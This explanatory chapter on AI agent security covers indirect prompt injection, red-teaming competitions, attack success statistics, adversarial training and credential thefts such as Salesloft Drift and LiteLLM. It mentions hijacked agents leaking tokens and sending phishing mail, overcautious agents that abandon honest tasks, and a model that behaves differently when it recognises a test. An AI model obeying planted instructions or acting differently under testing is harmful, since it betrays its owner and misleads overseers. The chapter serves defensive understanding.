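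Wiesner answered that headquarters could, if necessary, give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready to act as before. But this gives up most of the protection, since anyone who can force or persuade that officer can use the weapon. Keeping the code further away protects better against seizure, but makes it more likely that a legitimate user won't have the code when they need it.

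One disputed case suggests how far users may go to avoid that risk. Bruce Blair (2015), a nuclear security researcher at Princeton, said that until 1977 the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles was a row of zeros, which all the launch crews knew. The US Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable or launch the missiles. If Blair was right, the missiles had a lock for years that would not have kept the crews from using them.

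Most dangerous cargo cannot have a lock of this kind. A weapon needs a complicated mechanism to work, and a designer can make that mechanism require a code, but a toxic chemical is harmful as soon as someone opens the drum. A carrier can only delay thieves from using the truck or the pump or opening the container. It also has to let firefighters in when something leaks, even if the control room cannot be contacted. An AI agent's revocable credentials are more like the weapon, because the owner can require fresh approval for each use. However, legitimate work then stops whenever that approval doesn't arrive.

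## Takeover through what an AI agent reads

An outsider can take over a working AI agent without stealing a credential or breaking into a computer. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, he plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads, and they mislead the agent much as spoofing misleads a drone. Developers have made the best models much harder to fool since 2024, but testers who design an attack for a particular agent still often succeed.

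### From planted text to action

In the invoice job, a takeover would go through these steps:

1. The outsider sends the firm an email that looks like ordinary supplier correspondence and contains instructions meant for the agent.
2. The agent opens the email as part of its job, and the text joins the employee's instructions in the model's input.
3. If the model takes the planted text for part of its orders, it requests something that serves the outsider, such as forwarding a contract file.
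4. The harness confirms that the agent may use that tool and runs it.

Every part except the model has worked as its designers intended. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, treats the lack of separation between instructions and data in the model's input as the latest version of an old problem in computer security. Visitors could once get a website's database to run commands by typing them into a form that asked for their name. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. Developers mark where each part of a model's input begins and ends, and models learn to heed the marks, but nothing forces them to. Some newer designs instead enforce a separation outside the model.

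The agent has to judge whose instructions count for the task at hand. Telling it to ignore every instruction in a document would not work, because many legitimate tasks depend on such instructions. For example, a supplier may ask the firm to quote a reference number with each payment, or an employee may tell the agent to do whatever a colleague's message requests.

Kai Greshake and colleagues named the attack in 2023, when chatbots had only begun to search the web. Planted text could make those chatbots mislead their users, and it can now make an agent spend its user's money.

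### How testers measure the risk

AgentDojo, a public test that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, has the usual design. It simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank, each with imitation tools. In every scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across text containing an attack meant to make it do something else, such as send a file to a stranger. If the agent does so, the tester counts a hijack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a hijack.

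Testers also need to measure usefulness under attack, which is the share of honest tasks the agent still completes when someone has planted instructions in the material it reads. Suppose two agents each face 100 scenarios. One falls for five attacks and finishes 90 of the honest tasks. The other falls for one attack but finishes only 40 tasks, because it gives up whenever a document looks odd. The second agent has the lower attack success rate, but its owner would have to do most of the work by hand.

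NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test an agent running on the October 2024 release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. In the office setting, AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model and its defences had not changed, so an attack success rate depends on the attacks used as well as on the model.

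The testers developed the new attacks only for the office setting, but the attacks also worked in the other three. An outsider may therefore not need to know much about a firm's systems before trying an attack.

An attack success rate supplies only one part of the earlier formula for risk per trip, the chance that an attempt succeeds. It doesn't measure how many attempts an agent will face or how much harm a successful one would do, which depends on what the attacker gets the agent to do. CAISI tested attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate was far higher for some goals and far lower for others. An owner who saw only the average would not have known that attackers were likely to succeed in getting the agent to download and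 run a malicious program, which is serious because such a program can open the way to further attacks.

### Two public competitions

A small team of testers can try only a limited number of ideas, so some competitions invite the public to attack models for prizes. This is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get one of 22 models to break its rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Some participants played a dishonest user who asked the agent directly, and others planted text in material from third parties.

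| What the attacker wanted | Success when asking directly | Success with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The all-goals figure for direct requests also includes conflicting objectives, a category that was not tested with planted text. The gap between planted text and direct requests is widest for prohibited actions, where planted text worked almost nine times as often. That is the worst place for a wide gap because agents, unlike chatbots, take actions. Developers had probably put more effort into teaching models to refuse bad requests from users than into teaching them to distrust web pages.

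*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition that dealt only with planted text. In it, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered coding, using software tools and operating a computer. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without alerting the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model failed at least once, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

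The models, the scenarios and the rules for counting a success all differed, so the drop from 27.1% to about 3% does not show that agents became nine times safer. A rate per attempt also depends on the participants' strategy. Someone who needs 300 tries to find one attack that works has a success rate of 0.3%, but can then reuse that attack as often as they like.

CAISI, which helped to analyse the results, reports in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. Some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on the Chinese model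 Qwen but on none of the closed models.

This asymmetry is bad for owners of weaker models, because an attacker who puts a lot of work into beating the best-protected agents can then attack the others with little extra effort. CAISI had earlier found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. In some cases, the hijacked models sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details.

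### Developers' figures from 2026

Developers publish a system card, a document that describes the model and how they tested it, with each major model. Several cards from 2026 give attack success rates in enough detail to compare settings. VentureBeat took the Claude Opus 4.6 figures below from the card Anthropic published in February. The digital agency Digital Applied (2026) took those for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's June card. The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

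| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
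| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks from public competitions | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, with safeguards | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |

The setting made more difference than anything else in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen. One likely reason is that an agent using a screen sees whatever is on it, including advertisements and strangers' comments, and can click on almost anything. Owners should therefore look for results from a setting like their own, because a good coding result is weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks while browsing the web.

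Within each setting, the newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra's rate was less than a third of its predecessor's on the same attacks. Gray Swan, the company that runs the competitions, had collected those attacks in early 2026. According to Anthropic, its Mythos 5 achieved the best result to date on a Gray Swan injection benchmark in June. But the attacks in the Astra test came from contests held months before the model's release, so participants had presumably designed them for other models, and the NIST experiment showed that this can matter a lot.

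Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that resisting planted text is different from refusing to do harm. The model matched or improved on its predecessor in every injection test Anthropic reported. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can recognise that a web page is not its user and still do too much for a user with bad intentions, so a firm can't rely on injection tests for reassurance about an outsider who has got hold of an employee's login.

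### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

(1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

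| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

At 1% per attempt, an attacker has a better than even chance after 69 tries. Sending 69 emails costs almost nothing.

Measured results do not fit the assumption that attempts are independent. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 17.8% of the time on a single attempt at the screen. The formula predicts that this would rise to 78.6% after about eight attempts, but in the test it took 200. In CAISI's experiment, repeating each of five attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, while the formula predicts nearly 100%.

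The formula overshoots because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in 20 scenarios out of 100 and never works in the other 80. The average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts 65% after ten attempts. But by then the attack will have succeeded in almost all of the 20 vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, for a total of about 20%, and further attempts add almost nothing. The formula therefore overstates the risk to the owners of the 80 safe agents and greatly understates it for the owners of the other 20, and the average doesn't show which group an owner is in.

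Real attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because it treats p as constant, and a person who learns from each failure will improve. Tests in which attackers merely repeat themselves don't measure this improvement.

Some published figures also look more alike than they are because they cover different numbers of attempts. The figure is 8.5% for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's is the success rate per attempt in the competition, while Astra's is the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. If repeated attempts at a scenario are independent, Astra's figure is compatible with a rate per attempt as low as 0.6%. The attacks were different too, so the models are not directly comparable even after that conversion.

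An attacker who doesn't care which firm he robs can target many agents instead of trying one repeatedly. If he plants text where 10,000 agents will read it, and each has a 0.2% chance of being hijacked, he can expect 20 hijacks on average. Agents that run on the same model tend to fail together, even if their owners have no connection to each other. This doesn't change the average, but it means the actual number could be zero or several thousand.

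### Training the model to resist

Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions. Typically the developer's rules come first, then those of the business that set up the agent, then the user's requests. Web pages, files and tool results have no authority of their own. Developers train the model on many conversations in which these sources conflict, and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. A NIST request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists this "instruction hierarchy" among novel approaches to agent security.

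The ranking works better against users than against planted text. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions, and 99.79% of attacks through third-party content. Planted text is probably harder to recognise than a user's message because it arrives inside material that the model has to use for its task.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it, failed 3.77% of the time against attacks in third-party content and about 0.05% of the time against direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The less capable Terra and Luna models in the same family did slightly better on third-party content, failing 3.32% and 2.94% of the time. This fits CAISI's finding that more capable models aren't always more robust.

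Progress has also been uneven within OpenAI's range. Bao (2026) reported in *OpenAI: GPT-6 Shows Stronger Resistance to Jailbreak Attacks*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that two less expensive GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, resisted 97.13% and 95.80% of indirect attacks in October. The new Luna therefore failed to resist 4.20% of attacks, compared with 2.94% for the old one. The attacks may have changed between the two tests, so the new model is not necessarily worse, but a firm that chooses the cheaper GPT-6 model for its agent does not get Astra's protection.

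Much of Astra's improvement comes from adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks by practising against them. People write good attacks, but too slowly to train a model on. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built to produce these attacks. OpenAI trained it together with a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used as much computing power on it as on some of its largest training runs of this type, and does not make it available to the public.

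The second half of the defenders' reward matters because a model that learned only to resist attacks could do so by refusing to act on anything it reads. OpenAI reports that normal capabilities were unaffected and that its tests for excessive refusal found no problem.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of a public competition that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

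These results suggest that human competitions underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could do. Few outsiders could afford a system like GPT-Red today, but the price of a given level of AI capability has been falling quickly.

Training against GPT-Red made OpenAI's models much more resistant to injection attacks. One class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models almost always pass them.

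Appen, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, objects that a test every model passes no longer measures anything and is not evidence that the problem has gone away. It adds that a model that resists the attacks from one training loop may still fail in another language, with images, in longer conversations or with unfamiliar tools. Appen has an interest in selling more tests, but the objection is sound. GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, so its success against GPT-Red is weak evidence that it would resist a different kind of attacker. The Gray Swan results are better evidence because outsiders wrote those attacks. Astra's failure rate fell by a factor of about three in Gray Swan's test, compared with about 18 in OpenAI's own, though the two tests count attempts differently.

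### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks material before the agent's model reads it. It can block a suspicious document, remove part of it or warn the user. Some filters also inspect what the agent is about to do. The owner can add or update a filter without retraining the model, so it is a quick way to respond to a newly discovered attack.

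Nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, so most of a filter's alarms may be false. Suppose that the invoice agent reads 10,000 documents and one of them contains an attack. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents will raise about 100 false alarms, and will probably also flag the attack. An employee who has to check about 100 documents to find one attack may soon stop looking carefully. The firm could reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but the filter would then miss more attacks.

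A suspicious model has the same problem. Bao's article mentions that OpenAI's newer models sometimes mistook an ordinary obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. An agent that makes this mistake at work might ignore a genuine notice that a supplier has changed its terms.

The protection safeguards add depends on how persistent the attacker is. With safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases, compared with 78.6% without them. That is still far too high for the last barrier in front of a payments system. If a filter and the agent's model learned from similar data, they may also share weaknesses, so text that fools one is more likely to fool the other. The two layers would then protect the agent less than their separate results suggest, just as truck security devices protect less when they share one wireless link.

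Filters and training can do little about a lie that contains no instruction, such as false bank details sent in a supplier's name. Paying the wrong account is diversion, which a test that counts only hijacks would miss. The firm still has to confirm any change of bank details with the supplier directly.

### Attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a new defence against existing attacks, which were not designed to defeat it. A good result may only show that the defence stops those attacks.

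*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences using attacks adapted to each one. The defences, which included specially trained models and filters, were meant to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks (where a user gets a model to break its own rules). The originally reported attack success rate was close to zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

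The experiment gave its attackers advantages that a real outsider may lack. They knew how each defence worked and had plenty of computing power. An outsider may not know which filter a firm uses, and a provider can close the account of somebody who sends it hundreds of failed attacks. The twelve defences were also mostly research defences, and the experiment tested them one at a time, while a commercial agent combines several.

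These points weaken the result for any particular firm, but they don't make the original near-zero figures reliable. A firm can't rely on outsiders remaining ignorant of a product that anyone can buy and study. An attacker can practise unnoticed on his own copy of the agent and approach the real target only when he has an attack that works. The vending machine experiment followed that pattern. NIST's increase from 11% to 81% came from people who worked on the problem briefly and couldn't see inside the model.

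*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a similar case from August 2026 involving Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. Claude Code has a mode in which an automatic safety check replaces requests for human approval, and that mode had just become the default. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, an experienced security researcher, then designed his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time.

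The gap is too large to be chance. Zero failures in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4% across scenarios of the same kind, and Rehberger's result is far above that. His attack was of a different kind. It did not depend on telling the agent to do anything harmful, so an agent could be very good at spotting bad instructions and still fall for it. But he made only a small number of attempts, all using one attack that an expert had already found to work, so his result does not mean that 60% to 80% of attacks on Claude Code succeed. An owner needs both figures, the first to estimate how often the agent resists the usual attacks and the second to learn whether a skilled person who studies it can find a way in.

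With the same attention, experts continue to find vulnerabilities in newer models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, covers long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has managed. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has good reason to look hard for them, and criminals do too.

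A new version of a model can also be less robust than the last. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and compensated by making the models refuse more high-risk requests. A jailbreak comes from the user and an injection from a third party, so this does not show that GPT-6.2 is easier to hijack. But a firm that tested its agent in October would have to test it again after the upgrade. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model treats strange documents more cautiously when it detects signs of a test, its scores will overstate its safety in real use.

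OpenAI regards prompt injection as a long-term problem and compares it to online scams, which change as their targets learn. In describing a security update to the agent in its Atlas web browser, OpenAI says it uses automated red teaming to look for new attacks and tries to release fixes before criminals discover the same methods. Protection then depends partly on how quickly a fix reaches the agents. A developer can update a model on its own servers for every customer at once, but a firm that runs a downloaded copy stays exposed until it installs the new version.

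## Takeover through stolen credentials, accounts and tools

An attacker can also gain an agent's powers without prompt injection, by stealing the access tokens it holds, taking over the account its owner uses to give it orders, or tampering with a tool or software package it uses. Training a model to resist injection does not help against a stolen token, because the thief can use the token without going through the model. In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from a single chatbot provider to take data from hundreds of companies.

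### What a thief can do with a token

Agents usually use tokens to access other services. When an employee connects a chatbot to her firm's customer database, she approves the connection once, and the database gives the chatbot a token to use in place of her password. Many services follow a standard called OAuth, in which the program sends an access token with each request and, when that expires, can often exchange a refresh token for a new access token. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them.

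A thief with an agent's token can do everything the connection allows, from his own computer and at his own pace. He also escapes any limit that only the harness enforces. If the invoice agent's payment limit is one of these, a thief with the payments key can ignore it. The system's logs will show his payments as the agent's, and only details such as the network address may give him away. The token is genuine, so checking its authenticity won't expose him, whereas a shipper might spot the false papers used in a fictitious pickup.

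Thieves have begun to look specifically for agents' tokens. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec has warned of malware that can steal keys and tokens from several popular coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, held the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems, above all Salesforce, where many firms keep customer records. A hacker had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, from March to June 2025, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. The hacker then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the hacker got into the GitHub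 account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's investigators, describes how the thief used the tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, he exported large amounts of data from many firms' Salesforce accounts and then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. He also read email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift. The tokens let him do this without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce's core platform or deceiving the chatbot. The Record reported that Google knew of at least 700 victims by early September.

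One of them, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The thief first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days finding out what the account held and how much data he could request at once. On 17 August he logged in from a different server and copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. He then deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

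On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, which ended the thief's access to every customer's Salesforce data at once. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Cloudflare did not learn until 23 August that the theft had affected it.

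The stolen data still posed a risk after revocation because it contained other credentials. Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted keys and passwords into their support requests, and the company found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them and saw no sign of misuse, but they had remained valid for more than a week after the theft. A firm that loses one credential may therefore have to find and cancel many others, including some it didn't know it was storing.

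### Taking over the account that gives the orders

Many people direct their agents from a work account or a messaging app. An outsider who takes over that account can give the agent orders as its owner. The agent is more likely to follow these orders than text planted in a web page, because the model gives priority to the user's requests. The agent's logs will show an ordinary job from the usual account. If the attacker can also change the agent's settings, they can remove restrictions the real owner set.

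In April 2026, Okta, a company that sells identity management for AI agents, tested OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents, with several models (Kirk and Daly, 2026, *Phishing the agent*). In one trial, the testers assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's account on the messaging app Telegram and that the owner had given the agent full access to his computer. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed that showing a login token in the chat would be risky, but the testers got it to reveal the token after a few more requests.

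Some agents leaked credentials even though no account had been hijacked. An agent running on a small model without safety training was asked only to fill in a website's contact form, and it put its entire store of passwords and keys in the email field. Another agent handed over a token and immediately warned its user to revoke it. The Claude models often recognised suspicious requests and became more cautious afterwards.

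Okta chose the set-ups and published no success rates, so its tests are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Okta also has a commercial interest in concluding that firms should control agents' access more tightly. But the result of the Telegram trial doesn't depend much on Okta's choice of model, because a model has little information to distinguish an attacker from the owner when the attacker is using the owner's account.

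An attacker can use a stolen token to enter such an account. In March 2026, an attacker used a token stolen from Context.ai, an AI company, to enter the Google account of an employee at Vercel, which hosts websites. The attacker then got into Vercel's internal systems and began to go through customers' environment variables, settings where programs often keep keys. Trend Micro lists these steps as confirmed by the affected companies, but treats a criminal's claim to be selling the data as unverified. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, at least 19 days after the attacker entered the employee's account. If an agent like the one processing invoices had taken its jobs from that account, the attacker could have given it new ones.

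### Tampered tools and packages

An agent runs tools that its owner has installed or allowed. The harness checks which tool the model requests but usually not what the tool's code does. Someone who alters that code can therefore run their own program on the agent's machine, often with the same access to files and keys as the agent or its user. The theft takes place inside the tool, so it can happen even when the model behaves perfectly and legitimately requests an approved tool by name.

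On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the extension for the coding agent Claude Code was available for about eleven hours in the marketplace of the AI code editor Cursor. Cursor's *Security notice* estimates that it affected at most 5,000 users. The tampered extension collected details such as the user's name, email address and public IP address, and the names but not the values of environment variables. It also tried to give the attacker a lasting way to log in, but this failed on most computers because it required administrator rights.

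Cursor removed the extension, temporarily closed the marketplace and replaced its keys. It also worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, a 2026 report by the anoni.net community, adds that installing the next, clean version did not remove what the tampered version had left behind.

Users had little chance of spotting the tampered version. A security company's chief technology officer said it appeared under Anthropic's verified account in the marketplace. Cursor also installs updates automatically unless users change that setting. By 2 November, neither Anthropic nor Cursor had explained how the attacker published it there. An Anthropic employee said that nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems and that the attacker had used access to Cursor's marketplace.

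Automatic updates are normally good security practice because they deliver fixes before criminals can exploit a known flaw. But they deliver malicious updates just as quickly if an attacker controls the source. A firm can wait a day or two before installing routine updates, which gives others time to find malicious ones but leaves the firm exposed to known flaws a little longer.

Attackers can also attract users to a harmless "skill" before adding malicious code to it. Skills are packages of instructions and code that agents can load for particular kinds of work. Researchers at the security company Zenity Labs found that attackers had copied existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. An owner who checks a skill only when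 installing it would not notice the change.

### How one agent's key led to 49,000 downloads

LiteLLM is an open-source program that passes requests from other software to AI models. In October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of it after stealing a token from the company's own agents. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the sequence, based on LiteLLM's investigation:

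- On 27 May, someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to the platform that ran its agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
- On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the token that let the agents propose changes to code on GitHub. With it he obtained the tokens of two engineers.
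- On 21 October, he changed the release system and published the malicious version, which stole its users' credentials.

An outside researcher reported the release within half an hour, and the main public library for Python software blocked it after about an hour and 45 minutes. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to figures from the security company Wiz in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). One firm's systems may download the same package many times, so this figure is not a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon credentials.

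The key was usable for 136 days before the attacker first tried it. Removing the file did not affect copies people had already made, and revoking the key would have taken moments.

The agents' token also gave far more access than their job required. The agents only needed to propose changes for people to review, but LiteLLM says the token was "not scoped down" and belonged to the organisation owner's account. The attacker therefore gained control of all the company's code repositories.

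A release also normally needed approval from a special account that works only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to allow more frequent releases, so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. The system recorded two approvals, although neither engineer had given one, because it accepted a token as proof that its owner was present.

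### Shorter lifetimes

The simplest defence is a credential that expires quickly. Suppose an attacker steals the invoice agent's token at a random moment in its life and needs four minutes to do what he wants, about as long as the thief took on 17 August between logging in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and finishing the export. The attacker succeeds if the token has at least four minutes left. For a one-hour token, the chance of that is 56 in 60.

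| Token | Thief who acts at once | Thief who finds the token a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Valid until someone revokes it | Succeeds | Succeeds unless the owner has revoked it |
| Valid for one hour | Succeeds 93% of the time | Fails |
| Valid for five minutes | Succeeds 20% of the time | Fails |

The one-hour token protects very well against someone who finds an old token in a log or a public file. It would have made LiteLLM's mistake in May harmless by the end of that day. It does very little against a prepared thief who acts immediately. The Cloudflare thief explored for days before he exported anything. A one-hour token would have made that much harder, but he might have copied everything on the first day instead.

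Access token lifetimes can't shrink indefinitely, because a long job would then need many renewals, each of which has to be authorised. If a refresh token authorises them and is stored beside the access token, a thief can steal both and keep renewing access. Salesloft had to revoke Drift's refresh tokens as well as its access tokens. A thief who still has access to the system that stores the tokens can also keep collecting new ones.

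Cloudflare responded to the theft by replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. The thief had access for about four and a half days before the export, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had roughly a 65% chance of cutting off that access before the export, provided the thief could not obtain the new secret.

### Narrower scope

A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. A narrow scope limits what a thief can do with the token even if nobody notices the theft, so it is useful alongside a short lifetime. If LiteLLM's agents had held a token that could only propose changes to one repository, the attacker would have needed another way to reach the engineers' tokens and the release system.

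A thief who steals a narrowly scoped credential can still do anything within its scope. A token that permits only supplier payments is enough to steal money. Owners may also underestimate how much a narrow-looking permission covers. At Cloudflare, for example, the text of support cases included customers' access tokens, so anyone who could read the cases could also read the tokens.

### Tokens that work on only one machine

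A service can also refuse a token sent from an unexpected network address. Cloudflare recommends restricting outside connections to known addresses. This would probably have stopped the export from its account, which came from a rented server unrelated to Drift. But because Drift ran on Amazon's cloud, a loose rule might have allowed all of Amazon's addresses, including the server the thief used to explore Cloudflare's data.

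Cryptographic binding is a more precise method that ties the token to a private key, which the agent's machine never sends out. The machine signs each request with the key, and the service rejects any request whose signature doesn't match the token, so a copied token is useless without the key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a method of this kind for OAuth in 2023.

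When a token is bound to a key, a thief needs both, so the key must be protected too. If the key is an ordinary file next to the token, a thief can take both. A security chip can prevent anyone from copying the key, but malicious software on the machine can still use the chip to sign its requests. The tampered Claude Code extension tried to give its attacker this kind of access to users' computers. Binding also doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over the owner's account, because the agent then makes the attacker's requests from the right machine with the right key.

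### A separate identity for each agent

Agents often work under a person's login or share one credential. The logs then don't show who took each action, and revoking the credential to stop one agent also locks out the person or other agents using it. Giving each agent its own identity avoids both problems and lets the owner set each agent's permissions separately.

In a NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a project to demonstrate how firms could apply existing identity standards to agents. Delegation is one difficulty, because a payments system may need to verify which agent is making a request, which employee it is working for, and what she authorised it to do. An IETF working group is developing ways for programs to prove their identity to one another across different systems. Engineers have also submitted drafts to the IETF specifically about agents, including proposals for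 tokens that identify both the agent and its user. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it.

Better identity controls would have limited the LiteLLM theft, in which the agents held the organisation owner's authority. They are much weaker against hijacking, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions still signs in as itself.

Firms must also keep track of these identities. A 2026 survey by the security company Netwrix found that 76% of organisations did not fully govern or monitor the identities of their software, including AI agents, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. If such a firm creates hundreds of new identities, it may forget about them while their credentials still work.

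### A broker that keeps the secret

With a broker, the agent never receives the credential. It sends the broker a request, such as "pay invoice 312". The broker checks whether the agent is allowed to do this, adds the payments key, makes the call itself and returns only the result. Kirk and Daly point out that an agent can't expose a secret that nobody gave it. With a broker, the agent that emptied its store of passwords into a contact form would have had no passwords to enter.

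A hijacker can still get the agent to ask the broker for harmful actions, so the agent remains a confused deputy. The broker also needs to recognise the agent. If it relies on a stored token, a thief can steal the token and ask the broker to act for him, although he won't obtain the payments key and the owner can cut off his access in one place.

The greater danger is that a broker collects many secrets in one place. Many firms use LiteLLM itself partly as a broker for their keys to AI models. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes flaws, since fixed, that could have let an attacker obtain every model provider's key held on a LiteLLM server. Salesloft similarly held tokens for hundreds of other companies. A broker therefore makes small thefts less likely but a large one possible. Using one is worthwhile if the firm protects it better than it could protect each agent, which is plausible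 because there is only one broker to guard.

### How many firms use these defences

Most firms still rely heavily on permanent access. In a January 2026 CyberArk survey of 500 American security practitioners, 91% said that at least half of their privileged access was always on. Only 1% said their organisations had fully introduced just-in-time access, in which a credential exists only while a task needs it, though a firm that had converted most of its systems would not count towards that figure. CyberArk sells access management and benefits if the problem looks large, and its survey covered privileged access in general rather than agents alone.

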